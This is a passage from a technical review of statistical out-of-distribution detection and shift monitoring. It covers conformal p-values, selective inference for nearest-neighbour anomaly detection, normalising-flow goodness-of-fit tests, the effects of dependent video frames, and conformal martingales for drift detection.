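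The method computes a conformal p-value for each member of a pair, the new input and the held-out one, and divides both by the same weight, which is larger in contexts where anomalies seem common. If the new input is ordinary, either member is equally likely to have the smaller value. The number of held-out inputs that have the smaller value in their pair and fall below a threshold therefore estimates the number of false alarms at that threshold. The method adds 1 to this number, divides by the corresponding number of new inputs, and chooses a threshold at which the ratio is at most $\alpha$. The weights may depend on the new data as long as swapping the members of any pair leaves them unchanged.

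In simulations with 3,000 new inputs, the false discovery rate stayed below the 5% target. Sun, Sun and Zhao also applied the method to network traffic containing 1,000 attacks among 8,000 to 26,000 harmless records, with the hour of the day as context. It found more attacks than the same kind of classifier without the hour, and the gain was largest when attacks were rare. Because of the added 1, the method must raise at least 20 alarms at a 5% level if it raises any. It also needs as many additional held-out inputs as there are new ones, so a batch of 10,000 would use up the CIFAR-10 test set, leaving none for calibration.

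### Testing a whole dataset for contamination

With enough data, a two-sample test flags even trivial differences. But a dataset buyer may accept a few foreign images and want to know only whether there are too many. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the foreign share of a dataset exceeds a tolerated level.

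One of their statistics is the number of conformal p-values above a cut-off. Foreign images should have small p-values, so most of the large ones come from in-distribution images, and too few large p-values are evidence of contamination. If the foreign share is exactly at the tolerated level, the number of in-distribution images in the dataset has a binomial distribution. Given that number, the distribution of their ranks among the calibration scores is also known. Combining these two distributions gives a p-value for the whole dataset that is valid at any sample size. This p-value is conservative when foreign images also have large conformal p-values.

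Vejling and colleagues tried the test on photographs of retinas. A buyer had only 100 images, used 60 to train the score and 40 to calibrate it, and inspected 40 images from each of ten suppliers. The share of foreign images from each supplier varied at random between 0 and 100%. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the test identified 91% of the suppliers with any contamination. When the buyer tolerated a foreign share of up to 10%, the test identified 81% of the suppliers above that limit. With a limit of 20%, it identified 70%.

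In a harder check of false discoveries, half of the suppliers were exactly at the tolerated level. The false discovery rate was 10.6%, 7.1% and 4.9% for the three levels. A second statistic, based on one of the larger p-values instead of a count, had rates between 10.5% and 11.2%. Storey's correction may explain these small excesses over 10%, since the proof for multiple suppliers covers only the count statistic with the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

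### Power and uneven false alarms

Conformal calibration adds no power, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The k-NN detector that missed 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images at a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about as many with conformal p-values at the same rate. If the network gives OOD images the same embeddings as ordinary ones, they also get the same p-values, and a 5% test flags 5% of them. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise say that power depends on the detector and validity on the ranking.

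The ranking is valid only if calibration inputs and ordinary new inputs are exchangeable. Successive video frames, for example, are not exchangeable. Araz and Spannowsky show how large the error can be in a search for new particles. They calibrated a classifier on collisions from neighbouring mass ranges, but its scores for ordinary collisions depended on the mass. The resulting p-values implied an excess of about 46 standard deviations, although no new particle caused it.

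Even when the data are exchangeable and the p-values are valid, the false-alarm rate is an average over all ordinary inputs. If the rate were 14% for one lesion type and 4% for each of the other nine, as in the earlier ten-class example, patients with the first type would be referred unnecessarily 3.5 times as often as the others.

Calibrating each group separately, which Araz and Spannowsky call Mondrian calibration, gives every group its own guarantee. The group has to be known when the input arrives, so the clinic can't group pictures by true lesion type, but it could group them by camera or by the type that the classifier predicts. With predicted types, the false-alarm rate is correct among the ordinary pictures assigned to each type, but it may be different among the pictures that truly belong to that type.

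Calibrating each group separately also divides the data. If 990 calibration images are split evenly into ten groups, each group has 99, and the standard deviation of its realised false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7. A 5% test needs at least 19 calibration images in a group before it can flag anything there, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs at least 19,000 images if each class is its own group.

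## Methods that make the null distribution known by modelling it

The size of the calibration set limits how small a conformal p-value can be. A model of the data removes that limit by providing a formula for the null distribution, so a single input can have a p-value of one in a million. Stat-kNNAD gets this formula from a model of the noise in each image, and Signal in the Noise from a network that turns ordinary images into noise. Each method's guarantee depends on how well its model fits.

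### Signal plus noise

Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference*, introduced Stat-kNNAD for settings such as factory inspection, where examples of defects are rare. They treat an image with $d$ pixel values as

$$X=s+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\Sigma),$$

where $s$ is the true signal, roughly what a noiseless camera would record, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The covariance $\Sigma$ must be known or estimated from separate data. The signals themselves can be anything.

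The method first runs an ordinary k-NN detector, then computes a p-value for each input that the detector flags. The null hypothesis is that the input's signal equals the average signal of its $k$ neighbours. In a later version for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Niihori, Nishino and colleagues, in *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*, replaced the average with the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest total distance to the others. Their statistic is

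$$T=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert X^{\text{test}}-X_{\text{med}}\rVert.$$

If the two signals are equal, the difference contains only noise. If that noise is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the pair of images was chosen in advance, $T/\sigma$ has a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of the length of a vector of $d$ independent standard normals.

The detector can search for neighbours in a pretrained network's embedding, but $T$ always compares pixels. The test therefore does not require the embedding's density or intrinsic dimension.

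### Selection bias and its correction

A naive p-value is computed from the chi distribution that $T$ would follow if the pair had been fixed in advance, but the choice of pair depended on the same noise that the test measures. Picking the nearest neighbours makes the distance shorter than for a random pair. Testing only flagged inputs makes it longer, as does choosing the $k$ with the highest anomaly score, which the method allows. The naive p-value can therefore be too high or too low, but in the experiments it produced too many false alarms.

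A one-pixel example shows how flagging makes naive p-values too small. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation 1 and that an input and a fixed comparison image have equal signals. Their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so a detector that flags differences above 2.77 in either direction flags 5% of such inputs. Every flagged input then has a naive p-value of at most 0.05, so a second-stage test at the 5% level confirms every false alarm. For example, a difference of 3.5 has a naive p-value of 0.0133. But only 5% of equal-signal pairs reach the test, so the correct p-value is 0.0133/0.05, or about 0.27.

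Selective inference generalises this correction by computing the p-value conditional on the selection. If $\mathcal Z$ is the set of values of $T$ for which the detector would have made the same choices, the selective p-value is

$$p=\frac{P(T\ge t,\;T\in\mathcal Z)}{P(T\in\mathcal Z)},$$

where $t$ is the observed value. To find $\mathcal Z$, the algorithm holds everything fixed except the distance between the input and the medoid, and moves the two images closer together or further apart along the line that joins them. It records the distances at which the detector would still choose the same neighbours and flag the input. Many image networks consist of operations that are linear on separate pieces of the input space, so on each piece these conditions become inequalities with exact solutions. $\mathcal Z$ is then a finite set of intervals.

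If the null hypothesis is true, the selective p-value is uniform among the flagged inputs. If a detector flags 5% of the inputs that satisfy the null hypothesis, testing the flagged inputs at the 5% level raises an alarm for 0.25% of all inputs that satisfy it. The probability that an alarm is false also depends on how common anomalies are, so the p-value does not measure it, although Niihori and colleagues describe the p-value that way.

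Conditioning on more than necessary keeps the test valid but reduces its power. Cao, Dang and Vo (2026) explain this in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* for a detector that measures the distance from an embedding to a fixed centre. The p-value is easier to compute if $\mathcal Z$ includes only the linear piece that contains the observed input. In the one-pixel example, a difference of 4.5 has a selective p-value of 0.03. If the calculation also required the difference to stay between 4 and 5, the p-value would be 0.25. Stat-kNNAD and the method of Cao and colleagues avoid this loss of power by searching the whole line, which takes more computing time.

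### Validity and power in the experiments

Niihori and colleagues simulated 1,000 inputs for each setting, with 100 to 1,000 reference points. In the conference version, the data had five features and the method chose $k$ from 1, 2, 5 and 10. The selective test kept to its stated 5% false-alarm rate in every setting, while the naive test exceeded it. A 5% rate measured on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. They also tried a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the naive p-value by the number of possible sets of neighbours. With 100 reference points and $k=10$ there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ such sets, and the corrected test almost never rejected the null hypothesis.

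The power experiments shifted one feature of the input by 2 to 8 noise standard deviations. When all the data came from one normal distribution, the selective test and the classical Hotelling's T² test, which assumes such a distribution, had the most power. When the data points had different means, Hotelling's test raised too many false alarms, and the selective test had the most power among the calibrated methods.

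The image experiments used MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products and materials. Niihori and colleagues cut each photograph into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and compared each patch with 100 ordinary patches from the same position, using a ResNet trained on ImageNet to find the neighbours. They kept the 10 of 15 product classes that "seem to follow a normal distribution", and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 10. The table shows some of their example patches.

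| Product | Ordinary patch, naive p | Ordinary patch, selective p | Small defect, naive p | Small defect, selective p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.0002 | 0.0556 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |
| Grid | 0.0054 | 0.2403 | 0.0110 | 0.0251 |
| Wood | 0.0320 | 0.0910 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| Zipper | 0.0470 | 0.2770 | 0.0230 | 0.0380 |

These patches illustrate the correction and are not a random sample. Every ordinary patch shown has a naive p-value below 5% and a selective p-value above 5%. In the grid example, the ordinary patch has a lower naive p-value than the defective one, but the selective p-values reverse the order. Conditioning can therefore change how a detector ranks inputs, which conformal calibration cannot do.

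A factory would also have to consider how many patches it tests. A photograph of 900 by 900 pixels contains 900 patches. If the first stage flagged 5% of ordinary patches, the second stage would still leave about two false alarms per flawless photograph.

### What a rejection means

For most data, the null hypothesis is false even for ordinary inputs. Photographs of two different dogs have different signals, however little noise the camera adds, and neither photograph equals the average of its neighbours, which would be a blur. Using the medoid instead of the average avoids the blur, but the null hypothesis still requires the input to match one particular image. Patches from the same position on a factory part come closer to matching, but the grain still differs between pieces of wood.

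A rejection therefore means that an input differs from its comparison image by more than the noise can explain, not that it came from another distribution. With 900 pixels and independent noise, a 5% test on a pair chosen in advance has an even chance of rejecting when the signals differ by about 0.4 noise standard deviations per pixel. If the factory bought a camera with half the noise, half that difference in brightness would give the same chance of rejection, so a better camera could cause more false alarms.

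The simulations with different means have the same problem. If each input receives its own random mean, as the description suggests, the input and its medoid almost never have equal signals. The theorem does not guarantee the low false-alarm rate in these simulations, although the result is useful evidence about similar data.

The operator can make the null hypothesis more plausible by estimating $\Sigma$ from the spread among ordinary images, so that the "noise" includes variation in grain, lighting and position. But this assumes that ordinary variation is normally distributed, and it largely removes the freedom for the signal to be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their model, where all ordinary inputs share one signal and differ only by normal noise. That may suit aligned photographs of a bottle, but it describes CIFAR-10 poorly.

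The choice of statistic also limits which differences can lead to a rejection. For images, the February 2025 version compares only the average brightness of a patch with that of its neighbours, so it cannot detect a scratch that darkens some pixels and brightens others by the same total, even if the network's embedding shows the scratch clearly. The conference version compares the patches pixel by pixel and can detect it.

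Niihori and colleagues regard the assumption of normal noise as reasonable for industrial inspection but restrictive in the social and life sciences, where the noise is often unknown. In the conference version, they tested four other noise distributions, all very close to normal, and the false-alarm rate stayed near its stated level. They also say the method does not yet work with transformers, because the conditions for making the same selection become too complex. This rules out networks such as DINOv2 and Swin-T.

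### Turning an image into noise

Bomatter and colleagues train a continuous normalising flow, a reversible network that gradually transforms random noise into realistic images. Running it backwards turns an image into a vector $Z$. If the flow is perfect, the coordinates of $Z$ for ordinary images are independent standard normals, whatever the density of the images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a single such image provides 3,072 draws from a known distribution, and the method does not need two images to share a signal.

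This is a goodness-of-fit test, but it uses no nearest neighbours, reference points or distances between images. Its first statistic is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted coordinates $Z_{(1)}\le\dots\le Z_{(D)}$ with the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Bigl[\ln\Phi(Z_{(i)})+\ln\bigl(1-\Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

It responds to a wrong mean, spread or shape. For independent standard normals, it exceeds 2.49 about 5% of the time.

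Sorting discards the positions of the coordinates, so this statistic cannot detect a visible pattern in $Z$ if the values still look normally distributed overall. The second statistic detects such patterns using the power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation in $Z$ occurs at each frequency. The statistic is the spectrum's standard deviation divided by its mean. For independent normals this ratio is close to 1, and a repeating pattern raises it by concentrating the variation at a few frequencies. With 3,072 coordinates, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.026, so a value of 1.1 would be clear evidence of a pattern. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) used an earlier form of this idea, testing whether what remains of a single image after a model has predicted it looks like white noise.

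Bomatter and colleagues convert each statistic into the share of ordinary calibration images with an equal or lower value, and use the larger of the two shares as the OOD score. They compare this score with the flow's own likelihood, which is the density it assigns to an image, and with DoSE, which combines the likelihood with two related quantities. The table shows AUROC.

| Training data | OOD data | Likelihood | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
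|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

The likelihood does far worse than guessing on house numbers (SVHN) because the flow assigns high density to simple images. The new score does not have this bias. It did best in five of the six comparisons, but with CIFAR-10 as the training data it was weak on CelebA (celebrity portraits). Bomatter and colleagues had shrunk the portraits to the size of the CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images instead would have blurred them and made the two datasets easy to tell apart. They cite another detector whose AUROC on this pair was 99.9% with enlarged images and 50.2% with shrunken ones.

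On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, the score had an average AUROC of 85%, compared with 78% for DoSE. Its lowest AUROC was 60%, on images with altered contrast. The two statistics complement each other, since Anderson–Darling responds more to changes in brightness and the spectrum more to motion blur. The experiments compare the score only with methods that use generative models, so they do not show whether it would beat a k-NN distance.

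Even with a perfect flow, an OOD image can go undetected. Ordinary images as a group produce standard normal vectors, but a particular portrait could still produce a vector that passes both tests. The coordinates could also depend on one another in ways that leave the spectrum flat.

### False alarms with an imperfect flow

Because one image supplies so many coordinates, the test is also very sensitive to errors in the flow. If the flow gave the coordinates of ordinary images a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of 1, the average squared coordinate would be about 1.10, four standard errors above its expected value of 1. A 5% test of that average, with its threshold taken from the normal distribution, would then flag about 97% of ordinary images.

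Real flows make larger and more visible errors. Bomatter and colleagues found that patches of constant background remain recognisable in $Z$, even for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and suspect that the network's architecture is responsible. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) also reports that an image's edges can remain visible in $Z$. Because of these traces, $Z$ departs from the theoretical null distribution even when the data have not shifted.

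Bomatter and colleagues therefore set the threshold from held-out ordinary images rather than from the normal distribution. They use half of the images to convert the two statistics into shares and the other half to find the threshold for the combined score, which is the larger of the two shares. The second step is necessary because the combined score is not uniformly distributed. If the statistics were independent, flagging scores above 0.95 would produce false alarms for 9.75% of ordinary images.

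On CIFAR-10 test images, the calibrated rule's measured false-alarm rates were close to the stated rates. Tippett's method, which corrects the combined score by assuming that the statistics are independent, was only slightly conservative. It became much too conservative when the Anderson–Darling and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics were combined, because both respond to the same departures from normality.

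They also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets of $n$ images, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha+4\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac4\delta}+\sqrt{\frac1n\log\frac2\delta}.$$

For $\alpha=5\%$, $\delta=5\%$ and the 5,000 images in their CIFAR-10 validation set, this bound is 19.6%, which is too loose to be much use. Most of it comes from the middle term, which covers errors in the first half of the calibration data. That term is unnecessary for controlling false alarms, because once the first half has fixed the scoring rule, the second half can calibrate it whether or not the shares are accurate. Without that term, and ignoring ties, the bound falls to 7.7%. The realised false-alarm rate with 2,500 calibration scores has a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, by the Beta distribution for conformal p-values.

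After calibration, an imperfect flow therefore lowers power without raising the overall false-alarm rate, because the threshold has to allow for the flow's errors. It also makes false alarms more likely for ordinary photographs with plain backgrounds, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, than for photographs full of detail.

### What each null distribution requires

Both methods use the many coordinates within an input, so unlike exact coverage, they can detect a single foreign input. Stat-kNNAD can work with as few as 100 reference images, but it needs normal noise with a known covariance and an ordinary input whose signal matches that of its comparison image. Signal in the Noise makes no assumption about camera noise or matching signals, but it needs enough data to train an accurate flow. Bomatter and colleagues trained theirs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, which took about 20 hours on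 a graphics processor.

Dimension would be a further obstacle for a flow trained on a classifier's embeddings, because the mapping is smooth and reversible and therefore preserves dimension. If the embeddings lie on a 20-dimensional surface among 512 coordinates, no flow can turn them into 512 independent normals. Adding a little noise to the embeddings would give them a density in all 512 dimensions, but the flow would have to model a very thin layer around the surface, and any detail smaller than the noise would be lost.

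An operator can check either model by computing theoretical p-values for held-out ordinary inputs and testing whether the p-values are uniform. If they are not, the operator can still use the model as a score and calibrate it conformally. With 10,000 ordinary images, the uniformity check can verify a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1%, but not one in a million. The very small p-values that only a model can provide therefore depend most on the model being correct.

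## Streams of dependent inputs

The batch tests and the conformal p-values both assume that inputs are independent, or at least exchangeable. A stream can violate this assumption even when the input distribution has not shifted. Suppose a fixed road camera sends 30 frames a second to a classifier. Successive frames look almost the same, so their embeddings nearly coincide. Call a run of such frames a scene, and suppose each scene is a fresh draw from the distribution the model was trained for. A frame picked at random is then an ordinary input, but a thousand successive frames may show only a few scenes.

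### Clusters that look like a shift

The simulations in *Multivariate goodness-of-fit on flat and curved spaces via nearest neighbor distances* include data with this structure. Ebner and colleagues placed 10 centres at random in the unit square and scattered a tenth of the points within 0.05 of each centre. They replaced any point outside the square with one placed at random. Over many repetitions the points cover the square almost evenly, because a centre can be anywhere, but in any one repetition they form tight clumps.

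With $\alpha=0.5$, the test rejected uniformity in 100% of runs for all three sample sizes (50, 100 and 200 points) and every number of neighbours tried. The ten discs cover about 8% of the square. For points spread evenly over that 8%, the statistic with one neighbour tends to $0.886\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.25, far below the 5% cut-off of 0.78 for 50 points. Ebner and colleagues count these rejections as successes because the points were not independent draws from the uniform distribution. If each centre were a scene, a monitor using this test would report a shift that had not happened.

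With $\alpha=2$ and ten neighbours, the test rejected uniformity in only 2% to 5% of runs, but this does not make it robust to dependence. It rejects only when its statistic is large, so it would also miss a real concentration of inputs.

Video frames can cluster much more tightly than these points. Suppose the embeddings have dimension 20 and frames from the same scene are half as far apart as nearest neighbours in an independent batch. The balls' volumes then shrink by a factor of $2^{20}$, about a million, and the statistic for $\alpha=0.5$ falls by a factor of about 1,000. A longer batch hardly helps, because each frame's nearest neighbour still comes from its own scene.

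### Near-duplicates in a two-sample test

Dependence distorts the two-sample test just as badly. Suppose an operator compares 500 independent reference inputs with 500 new inputs, which arrive as 250 pairs of nearly identical frames. Each frame comes from the same distribution as the reference inputs. With $k=1$, the nearest neighbour of every new input is the other frame in its pair, so all 500 comparisons count as "same sample".

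A reference input has 499 other reference inputs and 250 pairs around it. These 749 locations are independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the closest. The nearest neighbour is therefore another reference input with probability 499/749, or 0.666. The expected share of same-sample neighbours is

$$\frac{500\times1+500\times0.666}{1000}\approx0.833,$$

compared with 0.4995 for independent inputs. For samples of equal size in ten dimensions, Schilling gives a limiting variance of 0.380, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.380/1000}=0.0195$ and

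$$z=\frac{0.833-0.4995}{0.0195}\approx17.$$

Using more neighbours weakens the effect but does not remove it. For $k=3$, the same counting argument gives an expected share of 0.586 and a $z$ of about 7.

Shuffling the labels one input at a time does not help either, because it separates the twins. The shuffled shares centre on 0.4995, and the real share exceeds nearly all of them. If the reference sample also consists of pairs, every input's nearest neighbour belongs to its own sample, so the share is exactly 1 and $z$ rises to about 26.

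### All alarms or none

Conformal p-values are more reliable for single frames. If the calibration set contains independent frames, a frame picked at random from the stream is exchangeable with them, and its false-alarm rate at the 5% level is at most 5%. But 100 nearly identical frames from one scene have nearly identical k-NN distances and p-values. The detector therefore flags all 100 frames in about one scene in 20 and none in the others. The average is still five alarms per 100 frames, but the standard deviation is 22 instead of 2.2 for independent frames.

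When the inputs in a batch are dependent, any conclusion about the batch that assumes independence is unreliable. At the 5% level, Fisher's test flags a batch of 100 if its statistic exceeds 234. If all 100 p-values equal $p$, the statistic is $-200\log p$, which exceeds 234 whenever $p$ is below 0.31. The test would therefore flag about 31% of ordinary scenes. The dependence that Bates and colleagues studied, which comes from sharing a calibration set, has a much smaller effect on a batch of this size.

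Dependence within the calibration set can also break the guarantee for single frames. Suppose the operator collects 1,000 calibration frames from only ten scenes, with 100 nearly identical frames from each. To get a p-value of at most 5%, a new frame must have a larger distance than all but 49 calibration frames, so its distance must exceed those of the frames from all ten scenes. A frame from an eleventh scene does so with probability 1/11, which makes the false-alarm rate about 9%. The operator needs at least 19 scenes to bring the rate down to 5%, however many frames come from each scene.

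### Dependence and drift

In these examples every new scene comes from the same distribution, so a long enough recording represents that distribution. Under drift, the distribution itself changes, for instance as evening falls or dirt builds up on the lens. Suppose the OOD scores of ordinary frames follow a standard normal distribution at noon, and their mean has risen by half a standard deviation by evening. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate at noon then flags 12.6% of ordinary evening frames, even if the frames are independent.

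A larger batch that covers more scenes represents a stable stream more accurately, but it also makes a small drift easier to detect. Whether an alarm caused by that drift counts as false depends on the operator's null hypothesis. If nightfall is part of normal operation, the calibration data should contain night frames in the right proportion.

Dependence between inputs and real drift are hard to separate in practice. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tests monitors that track a classifier's errors on real data streams. Thresholds calibrated on shuffled data should have given a false alarm in 5% of runs, but when two of the streams ran in their original order, the rate was between 68% and 99%. A correction for dependence, estimated from the first 600 steps, still left the rate between 56% and 74%. Those 600 steps were too few to measure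 correlations over long intervals, and real drift in the inputs also contributed. Calibrating on streams in their original order removed the false alarms but left almost no power to detect the corruption added in the experiment.

### Thinning and block permutation

The simplest way to correct for dependence is thinning, or keeping only inputs far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. In the two-sample example, the operator could keep one frame from each pair and compare 250 new inputs with the 500 reference inputs. This loses little information because the second frame of each pair added almost none.

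When correlations fade gradually, the operator has to choose a spacing between inputs. If the scores of successive frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further frame, it falls below 0.01 after 44 frames. At 30 frames a second, usable inputs are then about 1.5 seconds apart. But frames can stay alike for much longer while a car waits at a traffic light, and a spacing estimated on a busy road would then be too short.

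Block permutation keeps all the data and shuffles blocks of successive inputs instead of single inputs. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (Chen, 2019) uses it to look for the time at which a recorded sequence changed. The method links similar inputs in a graph, splits the sequence at every possible time and counts the links that cross each split. Unusually few crossing links suggest a change.

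Chen finds the null distribution by joining the end of the sequence to its beginning, cutting the resulting circle into blocks of length $L$ from a random starting point, and shuffling the blocks. Keeping the order within each block preserves most short-range dependence. The random starting point makes every input equally likely to land in any position.

In sequences of 200 ten-dimensional points with a correlation of only 0.1 between successive points, the ordinary permutation test rejected the null hypothesis too often. Permuting blocks of five points instead corrected this. For independent data with a change in the mean, power was 77.9% with blocks and 79.1% with ordinary permutation. For the correlated data, it was 77.5% with blocks.

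Chen considers only local dependence and leaves long-range dependence for later work. A correlation of 0.1 that shrinks tenfold with each further step is negligible after five steps. With the camera's correlation of 0.9, blocks would need about 44 frames each, so a 200-frame sequence would have only four or five blocks. Block permutation also assumes that the blocks are interchangeable when nothing has changed, so it cannot correct for drift.

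Keeping near-duplicates together in the shuffle can also remove a test's power. If both samples consist of near-duplicate pairs and the operator shuffles whole pairs, the one-neighbour share is 1 after every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1. The operator has to ignore neighbours from the same block or use enough neighbours to reach beyond it.

### Weighted p-values for a changing mix of inputs

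Weighting can correct for drift if the operator knows how the distribution has changed. Suppose that 20% of the camera's calibration frames show night scenes, and that a 5% threshold flags 17% of ordinary night frames and 2% of ordinary day frames. In winter, when 60% of frames show night scenes, the false-alarm rate rises to 11%. The operator can restore the 5% rate by weighting each night frame in the calibration set by 3 and each day frame by 1/2, so that the weighted set matches the winter mix.

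A weighted conformal p-value replaces the count of calibration scores with a sum of weights. If $s_{n+1}$ is the new score, it is

$$p=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\tilde w_i\Bigl[\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{n+1}\}+u\,\mathbf 1\{s_i=s_{n+1}\}\Bigr],$$

where the weights $\tilde w_i$ sum to 1, the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Equal weights give the ordinary p-value in its randomised form. If only the distribution of inputs has changed, from density $f$ to density $g$, the correct weights are proportional to $g/f$. Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. In the winter example, 1,000 weighted frames are worth about 500 equally weighted ones.

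The ratio $g/f$ is usually unknown. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates it as data arrive by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. A separate monitor based on a nearest-neighbour score decides when the inputs have shifted enough for the reweighting to begin. The main monitor uses the model's prediction errors, so it needs labels. It raises an alarm if the reweighted p-values still look wrong, either because the relation between inputs and labels has changed or because the estimated ratio is inaccurate.

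The weighted monitor was tested on CIFAR-10 images with increasing changes in brightness. When more than half of the images were clean and the rest had the mildest corruption, a standard monitor raised an alarm but the weighted one did not. The weighted monitor did raise an alarm when only 30% were clean and the rest had the most severe corruption. This tolerance is useful if mild brightness changes are harmless. An operator who wants to detect every foreign input has more reason for caution, because weights fitted to the incoming stream could also make a growing group of foreign inputs look ordinary.

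Weighting does not solve the problem of nearly identical frames. For a sequence of weighted p-values to be independent, Prinster and colleagues require that, given the unordered collection of past inputs, their order provides no further information about the next input. Video violates this condition because the latest frame predicts the next one much better than a frame from an hour ago does. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations.

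### Error control for repeated tests

A monitor tests every new batch, so even a correctly calibrated test eventually raises a false alarm. A 5% test on one independent batch a day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. To keep the chance below 5% over a year, the operator could divide 5% by 365 and test each batch at a level of 0.014%. If the p-value comes from ranking the batch among held-out batches, a level this low requires at least 7,299 of them. This correction also requires the operator to fix the number of tests in advance.

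Monitoring methods therefore control one of two other quantities: the probability of ever raising a false alarm, or the average run length, which is the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing changes. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends controlling the probability when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and describes the run length as standard when occasional false alarms are tolerable. It also warns that controlling the run length alone is not enough. A monitor that raises a false alarm almost immediately half of the time, and after 20,000 inputs otherwise, has an average run length of about 10,000.

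A conformal test martingale controls the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new p-value before seeing it. With the betting rule in *WATCH*, the wealth after $t$ inputs is

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\epsilon_i(p_i-\tfrac12)\bigr),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is $-1$ for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. If the p-values are independent and uniform, each factor has a mean of 1, so no strategy can make a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then reaches a level $c$ at any time with probability at most $1/c$. An alarm at 20 keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, and Hennhöfer and colleagues give the example of an alarm at 100, which keeps it at or below 1%.

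With $\epsilon_i=-1$, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45. Nine such values in a row raise it from 1 to 28, past the alarm threshold of 20. Near-duplicate inputs can trigger an alarm almost as fast with unremarkable p-values. If every frame in a scene has a p-value of 0.3, each multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and the wealth passes 20 after 17 frames, or about half a second of video.

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found an equally severe effect when monitoring a forecasting model. At every step the model predicted the next 96 values of a series, so the targets of successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. In simulations with no change and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most 3 of 60 runs should raise one on average. Under the same scoring rule, 2 or 3 runs did when every forecast had fresh noise, and 58 or 59 did when the targets overlapped.

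Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in that simulation because the targets no longer overlapped. On real series, the martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs. Thinning lowered the share of series with an alarm from 63% and 67% under two feedback schedules to 3% and 4%. Han and colleagues present these last figures as descriptive, not as proof of validity, because real series can stay dependent beyond 96 steps. They also found that a model that kept adapting soon adjusted to a lasting change, which then stopped showing in its errors. The errors of a frozen copy stayed high, so an operator whose model keeps learning has reason to monitor a frozen copy.

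### Fixed reference samples and late shifts

A classical conformal martingale ranks each new input among all earlier ones, including those that arrived after a shift. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that the p-values therefore become more uniform again as shifted inputs accumulate, and the shift becomes harder to detect. Ranking each input against a fixed calibration set avoids this, but it makes the ranks dependent even if the inputs are independent.

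Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate that dependence exactly. The $n$ calibration scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores fell into gap $j$, the next one falls there with probability

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}$$

when nothing has shifted. With 99 calibration scores, the first new score has a 1% chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the chance for the next score is 2/101, about 2%, because the first result suggests that the top gap contains more than its share of the distribution. A martingale that bets against these updated probabilities keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below the chosen level, averaged over calibration sets.

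The type of bet determines which shifts the martingale can detect. A bet on whether scores are generally larger or smaller than before misses a symmetric change, in which both very small and very large scores become more common. Kuang and Xia add a bet on how far a score's rank is from the middle. This bet detected symmetric changes that an earlier fixed-reference method almost always missed. They also prove that, for a fixed calibration set, no distribution-free monitor can exceed a certain power, however long it runs.

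*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives a guarantee for the specific calibration set in use. Its method deducts an amount from the return on every bet to allow for error in the estimated score distribution. With 1,000 calibration scores and 95% confidence in that estimate, the average rank must differ from the middle by more than about 4.3 percentage points before a bet of fixed size is profitable. Including the chance that the estimate is wrong raises a 5% limit on the false-alarm probability to 9.75% overall.

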